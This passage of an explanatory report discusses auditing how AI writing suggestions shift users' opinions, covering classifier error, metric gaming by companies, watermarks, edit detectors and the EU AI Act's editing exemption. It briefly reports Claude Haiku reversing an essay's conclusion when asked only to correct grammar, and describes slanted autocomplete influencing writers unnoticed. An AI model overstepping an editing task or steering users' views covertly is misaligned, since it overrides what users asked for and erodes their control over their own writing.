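An audit that logs suggestions also reveals much of what people write, because each suggestion continues their text, and the audit then links this record to their opinions. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets much tighter limits for companies that log AI output to help identify it later. These companies may log only the output, must give users control over what is stored, and must delete the logs once they have served their purpose.

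The audit needs more information than that, so it should be limited to volunteers who separately agree to it. The company could delete their drafts after the judges rate them and keep only the scores. Volunteers may trust the company more than other users, so the results might not apply to everyone, but the comparison among volunteers would still be fair. The consent form would have to mention both suggestions and opinions, which could put people on their guard. Their caution probably wouldn't hide much influence, since even explicit notices about bias didn't detectably protect people in the autocomplete experiment.

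A large audit would probably use a classifier for most of the texts, and its errors could make a shift in opinion look smaller than it is. Suppose the classifier identifies the correct side 82% of the time, as the classifiers did for Twitter posts on feminism, and makes errors equally often in both directions. If suggestions raise the share of texts in favour of closing the street from 40% to 60%, the measured share would rise from 43.6% to 56.4%, which is a shift of 12.8 points instead of 20.

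Errors that differ between texts written with and without suggestions are worse because they can make an effect appear where none exists. If a classifier labels polished prose as supportive, a tool that only corrects grammar would appear to influence authors. Judges should therefore check a random sample of texts from each group, and the researchers should report the classifier's accuracy for each group separately.

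Suggestions that change people's minds for good reasons are harder to deal with. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot corrected economic misconceptions. If a writing assistant did the same, the audit would show a large influence, and a limit that removed it would leave people less well informed. The formula measures how much people's views changed, so somebody has to judge separately whether they changed for good reasons.

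An auditor could check whether the suggestions were accurate and whether they left out important arguments. The auditor could also tell writers afterwards which side the suggestions favored, show them arguments for both sides, and ask whether they stand by their new opinion. Writers find some effects of AI more acceptable than others. When the UK researchers asked how acceptable various changes would be, the average score was 80.8 for seeming clearer and 35.0 for seeming more extreme. These answers are also an incomplete guide, because writers often preferred the AI paragraphs anyway.

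A reasonable policy might treat questions of fact and questions of value differently. Experts can judge whether a suggestion about tax revenue is correct, but they have no comparable way to settle whether the death penalty is just. A company therefore has less excuse for moving its users toward one answer on the death penalty.

If a regulator checks only one measure, a company can often improve its result without reducing the tool's influence on writers. It can meet a limit on suggestion length by showing shorter suggestions more often, lower the AI's share of the text with suggestions that people read but don't accept, or raise writers' sense of ownership by copying their style. Average stance can also mislead, because a tool's left-leaning suggestions on some questions can offset its right-leaning suggestions on others. Using several measures makes the audit harder to game, especially if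 an outside auditor chooses the questions after the company has submitted the tool.

Using more measures also produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 independent topics at the 5% level, a tool with no influence has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. The auditor should therefore choose in advance one main measure for the text and one for attitudes, and treat the other results as clues to follow up.

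### Tools that track AI text

Some tools show where words came from or how much AI changed them. They can help with parts of an audit, but none shows what the writer would have written alone.

The simplest option is a provenance display, which marks AI text on the screen, much as inline suggestions appear in grey. The code by Bontcheva and colleagues also allows a company's detection tools to show what proportion of a text the company's AI generated or changed, and where.

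For text, this detection relies mainly on watermarks, which slightly change a model's word choices to create a pattern that software can detect but readers can't see. The code doesn't require a watermark in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, because watermarks often don't work reliably in so little text. Uuk also reports Bontcheva's explanation that they can reduce the quality of very short texts. A 24-word suggestion is far below the 200-token threshold.

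A watermark also doesn't show whether an AI corrected an essay's wording or supplied its argument. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text that Claude has only proofread can carry a mark, while text that somebody has heavily edited or mixed into other writing may not. Anthropic also limits access to its watermark detector, mainly to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

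Other detectors look for signs of AI editing without needing a watermark. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, trained a model on pairs of human texts and AI-edited versions. For each word in a new text, it estimates whether AI edited the word and how large the edit was. Averaging these estimates gives the scope of the editing, Q (the share of words affected), and its intensity, M (the average size of the edits to those words). The overall amount of editing is

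S = Q × M

S is 0.08 if AI edits 80% of the words with an intensity of 0.1, and also if it edits 10% of the words with an intensity of 0.8. Reporting Q and M separately distinguishes light polishing throughout a text from heavy rewriting of one passage.

The detector scores a random edited word higher than a random unedited one about 88.5% of the time. It is worse at estimating how large an edit was, and its estimates for replaced words have a correlation of only 0.38 with the reference values. The overall score rises when AI edits a text further and falls when a person edits AI text. A designer could therefore use the score to check whether a tool meant to correct only grammar is rewriting much more.

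The score is a poor guide to whether the author's claims survived, though, because the training labels cover only words that remain in the edited text. A deletion has no label, even if it changes a claim substantially, as cutting "some" from "some researchers doubt this" does. In their code, Bontcheva and colleagues also judged that detection without prior marking wasn't yet mature enough to meet the requirements of EU law.

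### The EU's exemption for editing

EU law already treats help with wording differently from help with content. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. It exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Those already on the market had until 2 December, when iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that new marking obligations, including for text, were coming into force.

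The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the exemption. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. Under the guidelines, companies don't have to mark spelling and grammar corrections, translations, or minor polishing that doesn't change the substance, meaning, style or message. They must mark summaries, as well as paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning beyond minor corrections.

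A grammar tool is exempt when it corrects the verbs in one essay, but not if it reverses the conclusion of the next, as Claude Haiku did. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of whether a change affects "meaning, style or intent", but they don't give a threshold or a method for measuring this. A company would need its own test, such as asking readers to list the claims in a sample of texts before and after editing.

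Inline suggestions that add a sentence create new content, so they don't qualify as standard editing. The marking duty also applies to text that combines human and AI writing. However, the guidelines exclude very short outputs such as single words, and the code's 200-token threshold exempts somewhat longer ones from watermarking. Under the code, a file format that supports metadata, such as a Word document, should still record that AI was involved. Text typed into a web form has no such record, so a post could contain several slanted suggestions without any mark.

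Even complete marking would mainly help readers, because the duty to mark is meant to let people tell AI content from other content. Suggestions can change a writer's mind even when the writer knows exactly which words came from the tool.

The Act also requires organisations and professionals to visibly label AI text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They don't need a label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A columnist who wrote with slanted autocomplete would therefore normally need no label once an editor had approved the column. The exemption relies on human approval as the safeguard, but writers in the 2023 experiment also approved every word they posted, and most didn't notice that the assistant had influenced them.
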